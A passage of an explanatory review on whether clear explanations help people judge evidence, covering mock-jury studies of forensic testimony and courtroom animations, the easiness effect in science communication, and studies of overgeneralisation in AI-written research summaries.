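Some of this is reasonable, because a technique deserves less weight when the expert does not understand it. The participants' clear error was feeling that they understood the technique better when they had learned nothing about how it worked, though most still rated their understanding low. Jones and Haga acknowledge that experts are unlikely to testify that they don't understand their own methods. Their experiment also did not include a real technique for comparison, so it cannot show whether the effect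 makes jurors worse at telling sound methods from unsound ones.

A satisfying explanation can raise similar problems. Gittings and colleagues ran three mock-trial studies with 1,853 people in total, in which an expert testified that DNA on a murdered woman's car door belonged to the defendant. Jurors rated how satisfying they found the expert's explanation on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty verdict in the first study, 1.53 times in the second and 1.44 times in the third. Jurors saw experts with a doctorate as more expert than those with a bachelor's degree, but the degree had no significant effect on verdicts.

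Jurors rated their satisfaction with the explanation after giving their verdict, so those who had already decided to convict may have rated the expert who supported them more generously. The ratings therefore do not show that a good explanation caused the verdicts. In the third study, Gittings and colleagues kept the content the same but made one version hesitant and less clear, with "like" scattered through it. Average satisfaction fell only from 6.06 to 5.67. Jurors thought the hesitant expert less knowledgeable, but the change in delivery had no significant overall effect on verdicts. The paper reports an indirect effect through perceived expertise, but that estimate also relies on ratings that jurors gave after their verdicts.

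Gittings and colleagues advise lawyers to choose experts who can communicate clearly, which is sensible advice for winning a case. But the experiments do not show that clear communication helps juries reach the right result, because the expert reached the same conclusion, on the same basis, in every version.

### Matches and probabilities

Forensic testimony often relies on a number, and jurors can overestimate or underestimate what it proves. *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) used a mock trial built around such a number. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) summarises the case. A man in a blue hooded sweatshirt robs a bank, and police find a sweatshirt nearby with two hairs in the hood. The mitochondrial DNA in the hairs matches the defendant's.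 People inherit this kind of DNA only from their mothers, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it. Unrelated people can also share it by chance.

The prosecution's expert testified that 99.98% of white men would not match. At that rate, about six of the 29,000 local men would match by chance. The prosecutor argued that there was only a 0.02% chance that the defendant had not committed the robbery, and some jurors accepted this argument.

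This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, is to treat the chance that an innocent man would match as the chance that a matching man is innocent. If the hairs were the only evidence, the defendant would be one of about seven matching men, not counting his maternal relatives. The chance that the hairs were his would be about 1 in 7, not 99.98%.

There was also evidence that the defendant had a scar like the robber's, owned a blue hooded sweatshirt, and had recently shown off a large roll of cash. Suppose this had already persuaded a juror that there was a 50% chance the hairs were his. The true source is certain to match, and other men have a 0.02% chance of matching, so the match multiplies the odds by 1/0.0002, or 5,000, and raises the juror's confidence to 99.98%. The prosecutor's figure is therefore right only for a juror who starts at 50%, and even then it is the probability that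 the hairs were the defendant's, not that he robbed the bank.

The defence expert put the true figure at 99.80%, which left 57 local men who could match. For a juror with no other evidence, this cuts the chance that the hairs were the defendant's from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 58. For a juror who starts at even odds, it lowers that chance only from 99.98% to 99.80%. Jurors therefore cannot tell how much the experts' disagreement matters until they have weighed the rest of the case.

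The defence lawyer made the opposite mistake, claiming that the DNA was worthless because other men could have left the hairs. Some jurors agreed with this too, although evidence that narrows 29,000 men to about seven is very valuable.

Jurors can also take evidence for guilt as evidence against it. Forensic scientists may report the strength of a finding in words or as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding is if the prosecution is right with how probable it is if the defence is right. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) reviews research on how jurors understand both. If a juror thinks there is a 40% chance that the defendant is guilty, and an expert reports a finding that is four times as probable if the defendant is guilty as if not, the juror's confidence in guilt should rise to 73%. But in experiments published in 2013, Kristy Martire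 and colleagues found that jurors who heard such weakly incriminating evidence tended to become less sure of guilt. This "weak evidence effect" was strongest when the expert used words, such as "weak or limited support", instead of numbers.

The jurors may have expected stronger evidence from a prosecution expert and counted its absence against the prosecution. Buyers reason similarly when they assume the worst about a seller who shows no certificate. This reasoning makes sense if the laboratory would have found stronger evidence against a guilty person, but not if the test could only have produced weak evidence, as when the print comes from a common brand of shoe.

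In the trial that Martire and van Golde audited, only one of the 11 experts put a number on the strength of the evidence. Ten used vague phrases such as "consistent with" or "cannot be excluded".

### Notes, questions, checklists and notebooks

Dann and colleagues used the robbery trial to test four aids that reformers had proposed for juries. They recruited 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty and divided them into 60 juries of eight. All the juries watched the same video of the trial and then deliberated. Ten juries had no aids, and ten could only take notes. Three more groups of ten could take notes and use one other aid: questions to a DNA expert, a checklist or a notebook. The last ten juries had all four aids.

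The checklist had seven steps for working through the DNA evidence. The first was to decide whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's. Jurors who answered no were told that the DNA would not help them identify him. A later step was to choose how many local men could have left the hairs, with 6, 57 or some other number as the options. This step could help jurors avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, because it turns a percentage into a number of possible sources. The notebook contained the experts' slides, a glossary, a list of witnesses, blank paper and a copy of the checklist.

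Jurors answered eight questions about mitochondrial DNA before and after deliberating. The table gives the average number they got right.

| Aids | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

None of the aids made a significant difference before deliberation, and afterwards no group differed significantly from the juries without aids. Even jurors who had all four aids scored only 0.37 of a question higher.

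The aids looked more helpful in other comparisons. Juries with checklists, notebooks or all four aids did significantly better than juries with notes alone. But the notes-only juries had the lowest score of any group, and the only one that fell during deliberation, which made them easier to outperform. Dann and colleagues point out that their score was not significantly below that of the juries with no aids. The problem remains, though, because the aids looked helpful when compared with notes alone but not when compared with no aids.

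They also pooled the groups and found that jurors who had a notebook did significantly better than all those who did not (p = .039). The same comparison for the checklist was not quite significant (p = .061), although the National Institute of Justice reports that checklist jurors did better on a longer version of the test. The checklist comparison is also less clear because it counts the juries with notes and notebooks as having no checklist, even though every notebook contained one.

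Jurors who said they had used the checklist or notebook scored higher than the rest, even after an adjustment for education. But jurors chose whether to use these aids, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely both to use them and to answer the questions correctly.

Jurors liked all the aids much more than these results justify. Ninety per cent of those with notebooks and 69% of those with checklists found them at least somewhat helpful. Yet only two of the 20 juries with separate checklists tried to work through the questions together, and both gave up about halfway. Palod and colleagues found a similar mismatch with AI explanations.

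Although 59% of all jurors supported letting jurors ask questions, only 22% of those who could ask did. Most of the others saw no need, and nine said they had not understood the material well enough to ask anything. Jurors with more background in science and mathematics were more likely to ask, so those who most needed answers may have been the least able to ask for them.

Dann and colleagues suggest that checklists and notebooks worked better than taking notes and asking questions because they give jurors guidance, while notes and questions depend on the juror's own initiative. Critics object that a checklist may steer jurors towards a conclusion. This experiment could not show whether it does, because every jury saw the same evidence. A checklist that made jurors trust any DNA expert might have raised their scores as much as one that helped them spot a bad expert.

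Even without much aid, the jurors could judge some claims for themselves. The defence had suggested that the robber might be the defendant's half-brother on his father's side. About 90% of jurors understood from the testimony that mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother, so they could reject this suggestion because the half-brother would not share the defendant's. However, a quarter thought the samples were probably contaminated, though neither side had offered any evidence or argument for this.

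### Opposing experts and cross-examination

Courts also count on the opposing side to expose a bad expert, and people who propose having two AI systems argue before a judge hope for the same effect. But Milgrom and Roberts's case for rival parties assumes that the judge can understand the evidence they produce. In 2008 Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether a second expert helps jurors notice a flawed study. A defence expert described either a sound study or a flawed one. Jurors then heard either no reply, ordinary opposing testimony from a prosecution expert, or a prosecution expert's criticism of the defence expert's methods.

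Jurors convicted more often when a prosecution expert testified, whether or not the defence expert's study was sound. Even direct criticism of the study's methods did not help them tell a good study from a bad one. In Cutler, Penrod and Dexter's terms, the prosecution expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert's evidence but no more sensitive to its quality.

Cross-examination helped jurors more in an experiment by Salerno and colleagues. They put 192 students on 32 six-person juries and gave them a case about whether PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. Two experts described rat studies with opposite conclusions. The better study had a control group, a realistic way of giving the rats the chemical, and peer review before publication. The worse study had none of these. The side with the better study varied from jury to jury, while the experts' credentials and pay stayed about the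 same.

Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for each side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the worse study. Before deliberating, jurors in both groups found the two experts about equally credible. After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the better expert 1.55 points higher than the worse one on a six-point scale, compared with 0.40 points higher among the other jurors. Those who had heard about the flaws raised their rating of the better expert as well as lowering their rating of the worse one, so they had not simply become more suspicious of experts.

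The verdicts are harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation helped only the jurors who had heard about the flaws. Their statistical model supports this, but the raw averages do not. On a 22-point scale that combines verdict and confidence, jurors moved about 1.2 points towards the better-supported side whether or not they had heard about the flaws. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that fitted the better study.

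About 80% of what jurors said about the experts concerned the content of their testimony. Surprisingly, juries that talked relatively more about things like the experts' pay and credentials were more likely to reach the better-supported verdict. This result is fragile, since it barely reached significance (p = .048). Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who had already recognised the better study used these points to persuade the others. If so, the juries reached the right answer partly through arguments that would have worked just as well for the wrong one.

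In the experiment, no lawyer attacked the methods of the better study, which would have been a harder test for the jurors. A good lawyer with a weak case would try this, for instance by objecting that rats are not people, even though that objection applies equally to both studies. An explanation of a real flaw helped these jurors, but the experiment did not test whether they would have seen through a misleading one.

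### The limits of mock juries

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict. Many of them read a summary online for a few minutes and never deliberate. Even the Delaware juries, who watched a video in a courthouse, spent only about three hours on a case that Dann and colleagues say would normally take two to four days. Notes may matter more in real trials, when jurors have to remember what a witness said last week. The Delaware juries also failed to reach a verdict 23% of the time, compared with 2.5% for real juries in American federal courts and 6.2% for those in large urban state courts.

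In a mock trial, researchers can decide in advance which evidence is good, but they then judge verdicts against that standard rather than against the truth. Salerno and colleagues count a verdict as accurate if it agrees with the better study, though a badly run study can still reach a correct conclusion. Helm relied on eight experts to confirm that the weak case did not justify a conviction. Dann and colleagues made the robbery case ambiguous on purpose, so when 26 of their 60 juries acquitted and 20 convicted, there was no way to tell which were right.

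Researchers usually can't find out whether a real jury was right. The Court of Appeal took seven years to quash Sam Hallam's conviction. Cases like his show which evidence has misled juries, but not how often juries go wrong, and guilty people who are acquitted have little reason to admit it.

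## Do charts and animations in court inform jurors or sway them?

In real trials, experts show jurors charts, models and computer animations. American lawyers and judges have long assumed that these strongly influence jurors, and lawyers have promoted animation as a way to win cases. *Seeing is believing; or is it?* (Bennett, Leibman and Fetter, 1999) quotes a federal court in Pennsylvania that feared jurors would give an animated accident "undue weight".

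A party can offer a display as evidence to prove a disputed fact. An engineer might enter the speeds of two trucks into a computer model and offer the resulting film as proof of how they collided. An illustrative aid only helps jurors follow a witness or lawyer, as when a surgeon points to a drawing of a spine. Lawyers have used "demonstrative evidence" for both, but the committee that drafted the new federal rule on illustrative aids prefers to reserve it for displays offered as proof.

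### Rule 107

Federal Rule of Evidence 107 took effect in December 2024. Under the rule, a judge may allow an illustrative aid unless its dangers substantially outweigh its usefulness in helping jurors understand the evidence or argument. The dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time. A judge may therefore allow an aid even if its usefulness and dangers are about equal.

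An illustrative aid is not evidence, and jurors may not have it during deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. The reason, according to the committee's note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, is that jurors left alone with an aid might give too much weight to the witness who used it. If jurors get the aid, the judge must tell them, if either party asks, that it does not prove any fact.

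Under this test, judges weigh how much an aid helps jurors understand the evidence, but jurors can also understand a false account. An animation can help them follow the testimony even when the reconstruction it shows is mistaken. The committee recognised that an aid can distort or oversimplify the evidence, but a judge has to spot the distortion before the jury sees it. The rule also lets judges decide whether a party must show its aid to the other side in advance. An opponent who first sees a complex animation in court has little time to find its weak points.

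In *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts*, Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) counted at least 18 federal decisions on the rule by September 2025. In Nebraska, a judge refused to exclude an expert's animations because the expert could use them as illustrative aids. In a New York trade secrets dispute, one party had made videos from screenshots of two computer programs. The judge held that the videos could be evidence if the party showed that the screenshots were authentic, and could still be illustrative aids if it did not. Jurors may therefore see the same display even if it is not admitted as evidence.

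In March 2025 a federal appeals court reviewed a patent trial in which jurors had taken one side's chart into their deliberations. The court called any error harmless because the chart did not differ materially from the evidence already admitted. That reasoning addresses the risk that a chart adds something new, but not the committee's worry about emphasis, since a chart drawn entirely from admitted evidence can still leave out the other side's best facts.

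The same test has applied in North Dakota's courts since March 2026, under *Rule 107. Illustrative Aids* (2026). A separate federal proposal, Rule 707, would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony. The federal judiciary took public comments on the proposal until February 2026.

### Did he fall or jump?

Most experiments on courtroom visuals concern animations, although the Delaware juries' notebooks did contain the experts' slides. In the best-known experiment, from 1997, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Meghan Dunn showed mock jurors a trial about whether a man who fell to his death from a building had slipped or jumped. The main physical clue was how far his body lay from the building. Some jurors learned that it was 5 to 10 feet away, which suggests a slip, and others that it was 20 to 25 feet away, which suggests a jump.

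The distance matters because it depends on how fast the man left the roof. If the roof was 15 metres high and he left it horizontally, he would take √(2 × 15/9.8), or about 1.75 seconds, to reach the ground. To land 5 to 10 feet away, he must have left at 0.9 to 1.7 metres per second, roughly walking pace. To land 20 to 25 feet away, he needed 3.5 to 4.4 metres per second, which takes a run or a hard push. Few jurors would do this calculation, and most people have poor intuitions about falling objects.

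Kassin and Dunn ran two experiments in which some jurors only heard how far away the body landed, while others also saw an animation. In the first, the animation was neutral, and jurors who saw it gave verdicts that fitted the physical evidence more often. In the second, the two sides used animations of their own theories, so an animation could show the man slipping even when the body lay 20 to 25 feet away. Jurors who saw these animations went against the physical evidence more often. Norris (2010), in *Animating justice?*, notes that some participants came to believe that a falling body could land that far out.

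Pairing each film with each distance serves the same purpose as Helm's strong and weak eyewitness cases. If a film of a jump raises "jumped" verdicts as much when the body lay 5 feet away as when it lay 25 feet away, the film has swayed jurors without informing them.

### When animation changes verdicts

Rempel and Burke (2023), in *Technology on trial*, used a similar design for a murder case. They gave 238 students a transcript with testimony from eight witnesses and played them the defendant's account. Some students only heard this account, some also saw still images, and some saw an animation of his version. Other key testimony either supported his account or conflicted with it. The odds of acquittal were about five times as high with the animation as with still images or no visual aid (odds ratio 5.08), whether or not the other testimony supported him.

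Suppose that without an animation, jurors acquit 50% of the time when the defendant's story has support and 30% of the time when it does not. If the animation multiplies the odds of acquittal by 5.08, these rates rise to 84% and 69%. Acquittals increase sharply, but d′, which measures how well jurors tell the two cases apart, barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.49.

Rempel and Burke call the animation's effect facilitative when other testimony supported the defendant and prejudicial when it did not. But an animation that sways jurors equally in both cases is very close to an explanation that only persuades. The evidence that it swayed them equally is weaker than the evidence that it swayed them at all, because it rests on finding no significant difference between the two cases. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

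Bennett and colleagues found that showing simulations to juries had no effect. They made a four-hour video of a trial based on a real Indiana case, in which a 16-year-old driver pulled out onto a highway and collided with a pizza company's truck. Her expert testified that the truck was going 50 miles per hour when it hit her, and that at 40, the speed on a warning sign, it would have missed her by about 62 feet. The expert showed this to 45 student juries in seven simulations lasting about two minutes in total. Another 38 juries heard the same conclusions but saw only an aerial photograph and a chart.

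Juries that saw the simulations put 36.2% of the fault on the defendants, compared with 37.3% for juries that didn't. Bennett and colleagues wondered whether the rest of a long trial had weakened the simulations' effect, so they had another 104 students decide individually, right after the expert's testimony. Again, the simulations made no significant difference. Yet the lawyer who had used them in the real trial was convinced, after interviewing the jurors, that the simulations had been decisive.

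Bennett and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that jurors know about driving and could picture the near miss from the expert's words. This fits an experiment published in 2006 by Dunn, Peter Salovey and Neal Feigenson, in which animation influenced verdicts about a plane crash but not about a car accident. If familiarity is the reason, animation influences jurors most when they know least about the subject and are least likely to notice a mistake in it.

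### Hindsight and camera angles

An animation can be accurate and still mislead jurors about what a driver could have known. Negligence cases often depend on whether someone should have seen an accident coming, and people who know that it happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. *Computer animations used in court colored by bias, researchers say*, from the University of Illinois News Bureau, describes how Neal Roese and colleagues studied this bias in 2006 with 117 students and animations made for real court cases. In one 19-second film, a car tries to overtake an 18-wheeler and hits an oncoming truck.

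Some students saw the films only up to a point before the crash and estimated how likely various outcomes were. Others saw the crash and then had to make the same estimates as if they hadn't seen it. A comparison group read text with diagrams. Students who knew the outcome couldn't ignore it, and animation could double this bias. Roese told the university that animation makes people "more punitive", but the students estimated likelihoods, not penalties.

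Stopping the animation early does not completely solve the problem. The published paper, *The Propensity Effect*, also reports a reversal of hindsight bias. When an animation stopped just before the crash, students who had not seen the outcome thought a crash more likely than students who had.

The camera angle can also affect whom viewers blame. Norris showed people the same two-car collision from one of three viewpoints. When the view faced Car 1, 92% of participants blamed that car, compared with 43% for an overhead view and 34% for a view from inside. All three films showed the same movements, so none was false, but someone who saw only one could not tell how much the angle had affected their judgement.

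### Details that nobody measured

A witness can testify that two cars collided without saying how fast they were going, but an animator has to give each car a speed and a position in every frame, whether or not anyone measured them. In the animation, the assumed details look as certain as the measured ones.

In the Indiana case, the expert calculated the truck's speed from the marks the vehicles left as they slid, using a coefficient of friction of 0.70 for dry road. The calculated speed varies with the square root of that number, so a coefficient of 0.60 would have given about 46 miles per hour instead of 50. The expert also assumed that the girl had pulled out from the edge of the highway, which he said favoured the defence. The truck driver testified that she had started from a stop sign 26 feet back, and the defence's expert put the truck's speed at 30 to 35 miles per hour. None of the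 seven simulations showed either version, so jurors learned of the disagreements only from testimony.

Movement makes the assumptions harder to spot. Spiesel, Battye and Feigenson, in *Animating the Bomber*, note that the flow of images makes it hard to attend to the details of any one frame, while the motion makes the scene more lifelike. Norris (2014), in *The influence of computer generated animations on juror decision making*, adds that jurors normally piece together a story from testimony that arrives out of order. An animation gives them a finished story that is easy to take in, and they may mistake that ease for truth. Norris also cites an experiment in which people remembered an expert's testimony better two weeks later if they had seen an animation with it. That helps when the testimony is right, but people would also remember a wrong reconstruction just as well.

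The prosecution's animation of the 2007 murder of Meredith Kercher, a British student in Italy, is an extreme example. No camera had recorded the killing, and the forensic evidence was in dispute. Yet the jurors watched computer-generated figures of three defendants attack Kercher, with Amanda Knox striking the fatal blow. Real photographs of Kercher's injuries appeared between the scenes, but they couldn't show who had injured her. The court convicted Knox and Raffaele Sollecito in 2009, and Italy's highest court finally acquitted both in 2015. Nobody can say how much the animation contributed to the convictions.

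### Animations that a juror could test

Norris contrasts the Kercher film with one from the trial of Robert Murtha, a Connecticut police officer. The Murtha film combined animation with real video footage, so jurors could compare the animation with the footage, at least for the moments and angles the camera had captured.

When there is no footage, an animator could draw measured positions in solid colour and assumed ones in outline, so that jurors could see which parts depended on the expert's judgement. The animator could also keep the most important inputs on the screen, along with the range of values that the evidence allows. In Kassin and Dunn's case, a caption giving the man's speed as he left the roof could have shown jurors that he was moving at running speed, although he had supposedly slipped.

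The expert could also rerun the animation with the other side's figures. If the truck misses the car wherever the girl started from, jurors can stop arguing about that. If the result changes, they know they have to settle where she started. Showing the collision from several viewpoints would make the effect of the angle easier to notice. To counter hindsight bias, the accident analyst Michael Dilich, who worked with Roese, has joined two colleagues in proposing a "foresight diagram", which emphasises how little the driver knew when the danger first appeared.

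No one appears to have tested whether any of these features helps jurors tell a sound reconstruction from an unsound one. Bennett and colleagues came closest. Their expert replayed the crash at 40 and 45 miles per hour, but the other juries heard the same alternatives described in words, and no jury saw a faulty simulation. A proper test could extend Kassin and Dunn's design by showing jurors sound and unsound animations, with and without the assumptions marked.

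It is hard to predict how jurors would respond if animations marked their assumptions. They might doubt every animation, including the well-founded ones, or they might trust the animations too much, since Norris suggests that a more "scientific" look can make an animation seem more accurate than the reconstruction behind it.

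## When does clear science communication leave readers overconfident?

Someone reading about a new drug usually depends on a journalist, a press office or an AI model to explain the research. Unlike a juror, they have no judge to screen the evidence or opposing lawyer to challenge it. A clear explanation helps, but it can also leave readers feeling that they understand a subject, or can judge a claim about it, when they can't. Readers are overconfident when they are surer than their accuracy justifies. Many experiments on this measure only how sure people feel, which isn't enough to show overconfidence, because readers who have become better at judging claims should feel surer.

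### Knowing how a zipper works

Most people overestimate how well they understand things like zippers until they try to explain them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood how 48 things worked, including zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their scores fell.

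People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Chad notices that no answer comes to mind, but someone who doesn't know how a zipper works can still picture the teeth and the slider, and may mistake that picture for an understanding of the mechanism. Other people's knowledge can also make someone feel they understand, as it did for Jones and Haga's mock jurors. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that search engines and AI models may add to the illusion, because people can confuse easy access to an answer with knowing it.

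Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans about political policies, in experiments that Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. People who had to explain in detail how a policy would work rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who only listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did neither. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, explaining again lowered people's confidence in their understanding but did not moderate their positions.

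Trying to explain how something works may make people humbler about their knowledge in general, much as some expert testimony makes jurors doubt every eyewitness. In three preregistered studies in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zipper works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. This casts doubt on the usual account, which is that explaining forces people to notice particular gaps in what they know. General humility is useful to a reader who is about to act on an article, but it doesn't help them judge whether the article is correct.

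### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether mentioning the brain makes a bad explanation more satisfying. One finding they asked people to consider was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what we know. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was the circular claim that people make mistakes about what others know because they are worse at judging other people's knowledge. Half the explanations of each kind also included a reference to brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning.

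On a scale from −3 to 3, the 81 people without training in neuroscience rated good explanations 0.86 on average and circular ones −0.73. Adding irrelevant neuroscience changed these averages to 0.90 and 0.16, shrinking the gap from 1.59 points to 0.74. The added neuroscience also misled students taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience, but not experts in the field.

*Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* cites later work by Weisberg's group in which the effect didn't depend on the length of the explanation or on jargon. In one of those experiments, people chose between a good and a bad explanation. They usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. In that case they were worse at telling good explanations from bad ones, but the experiment didn't test whether they could tell true claims from false ones, because the findings being explained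 were real.

Neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying to people without improving them. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes, or label a phenomenon without explaining it.

### The brain-image effect that faded

Pictures of the brain may be more persuasive than words about it. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 students three invented news articles with poor reasoning. One article's argument was that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated whether the reasoning in each made sense. They gave the highest ratings to articles with a brain image.

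The effects in this and two further experiments were small to medium, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations. The second experiment compared brain images with a less familiar kind of brain map, and its result (t = 1.85) was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, the more lenient kind. In the third, students who read a BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans agreed more with its conclusion when it included a brain image, but were no more likely to think its headline fair.

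Many researchers cited the finding as proof that brain images mislead the public. In 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues reported that they had tried to build on it and failed. They then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, combined the results with the original data, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence.

Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, add that even the original result did not show that people were misled. McCabe and Castel had treated the image and the bar graph as equally informative, but a bar graph shows only how active a region was. An image can also show where in the region the activity was, which is relevant to whether two tasks use the same part of the brain. Readers may therefore have had some reason to find the image more convincing.

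Experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer and colleagues, described in KNKX (2013), suggest that brain images may still have an effect when something draws attention to the image and people have little else to go on. But the original finding no longer supports a general warning about brain images.

### Easy articles and confident readers

Psychologists have found more consistent evidence that readers trust simple writing. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople easy and difficult versions of scientific arguments. In one of the group's experiments on medical claims, the easy version replaced the difficult version's many technical terms with familiar words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, felt surer of their own judgement and were less inclined to ask an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

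Lisa Scharrer's group found the same with real journalism in *When science becomes too easy* (2017). According to *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017), 73 Germans advised an imaginary friend on health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They read two articles from publications for experts and two from popular outlets such as the tabloid *Bild*. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and saw less need for an expert. Real articles also differ in tone and number of caveats, so the 2012 experiments are better evidence that easy wording causes the effect.

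Plain language has a similar effect in videos. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 German students cartoons about four psychology studies. The soundtrack was either the scientific abstract or a plain-language summary. On seven-point scales, viewers of the plain version rated the studies as more credible (5.16 against 4.56) and felt more able to evaluate them (3.52 against 3.11). They were not significantly more willing to decide without further information. A four-and-a-half-minute video warning about the easiness effect made no difference.

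These readers may not be overconfident, since even with the plain version the students' average confidence was below the middle of the scale. Scharrer's group, like Hardwig, argues that following an argument does not give a layperson the background to judge it. But a reader who can follow an argument has a better chance of noticing that it is circular, and most of these experiments did not ask readers to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. The strongest evidence of a problem is that easy wording has raised agreement with accurate claims, invented claims and plausible false ones. Those results come from separate experiments, but together they fit the definition of a merely persuasive explanation.

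Telling readers that a topic is complex or controversial weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) tested 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Easy wording influenced their judgement only when the text agreed with them. Reading a text that contradicted them seems to have reminded them how little they knew, even when the text was simple.

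### Summaries written by AI

AI models can simplify research in seconds, which can help readers understand it. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, 341 adults read a hospital letter about a patient's diagnosis and treatment. The median comprehension score was 4 for those who read GPT-4's version and 2 for those who read the ordinary letter. But a patient reading such a letter mostly needs to know what the doctor has decided, while a reader of research news has to judge how far to believe it. A clear summary that overstates the evidence makes that judgment harder.

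Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity ("62% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows how many AI summaries of the same 100 abstracts had one.

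| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries by human experts, and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. All these models are now old, so the rates may no longer apply. The measure is also strict, since it counts a summary as broader if it changes "reduced" to "reduces", even if the drug does work in general.

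Such small changes affect readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate research conclusions. Some were "generics", which don't specify how many people they apply to or which ones, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still. A scientist may therefore write a generic as shorthand for a limited result, and both an AI model summarising it and a layperson reading the summary may interpret it more broadly than the scientist intended.

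An AI model given only a paper's abstract may also miss doubts expressed in the full text. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals. Still, abstracts are often free when the full paper is not, so many AI summaries probably rely on them.

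### Counting women instead of multiplying percentages

Some ways of simplifying a claim do make readers more accurate. The best-known example comes from Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, who in 1995 gave 60 students problems like this one. In a screening programme, 1% of women have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman who tests positive to have cancer?

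Many people say about 80%. The correct calculation divides the share of women who have cancer and test positive by the share of all women who test positive:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave the same information in what they called natural frequencies. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

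The second version is easier because someone has already done part of the calculation. The 80% refers to a small group of women and the 9.6% to a group 99 times as large, so the reader can't compare the two percentages directly. The counts of 8 and 95 already reflect the sizes of the groups, so the reader only has to add and divide. Writing "80 out of 100" and "96 out of 1,000" would lose this advantage, because the reader would have to account for the 1% separately.

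Students reached the right answer by sound reasoning in 46% of problems with natural frequencies and 16% of those with percentages. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found much lower typical rates, about 24% and 4%. Natural frequencies greatly improve accuracy, but most people still get the answer wrong unless someone shows them the last step.

Natural frequencies, which present the evidence as counts of people, let a layperson check the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. A patient who has the counts can catch a doctor who wrongly tells her that a positive test means an 80% chance of cancer. But she can't tell whether the doctor has the counts right, so she still has to trust someone for the evidence.

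### Lessons in doubting a treatment claim

Another approach is to teach people what to ask. The Informed Health Choices project, an international group of health researchers, lists concepts that help people assess claims about treatments. One is that a person who recovers after taking a remedy might have recovered anyway, so a fair test needs a similar group who did not take it.

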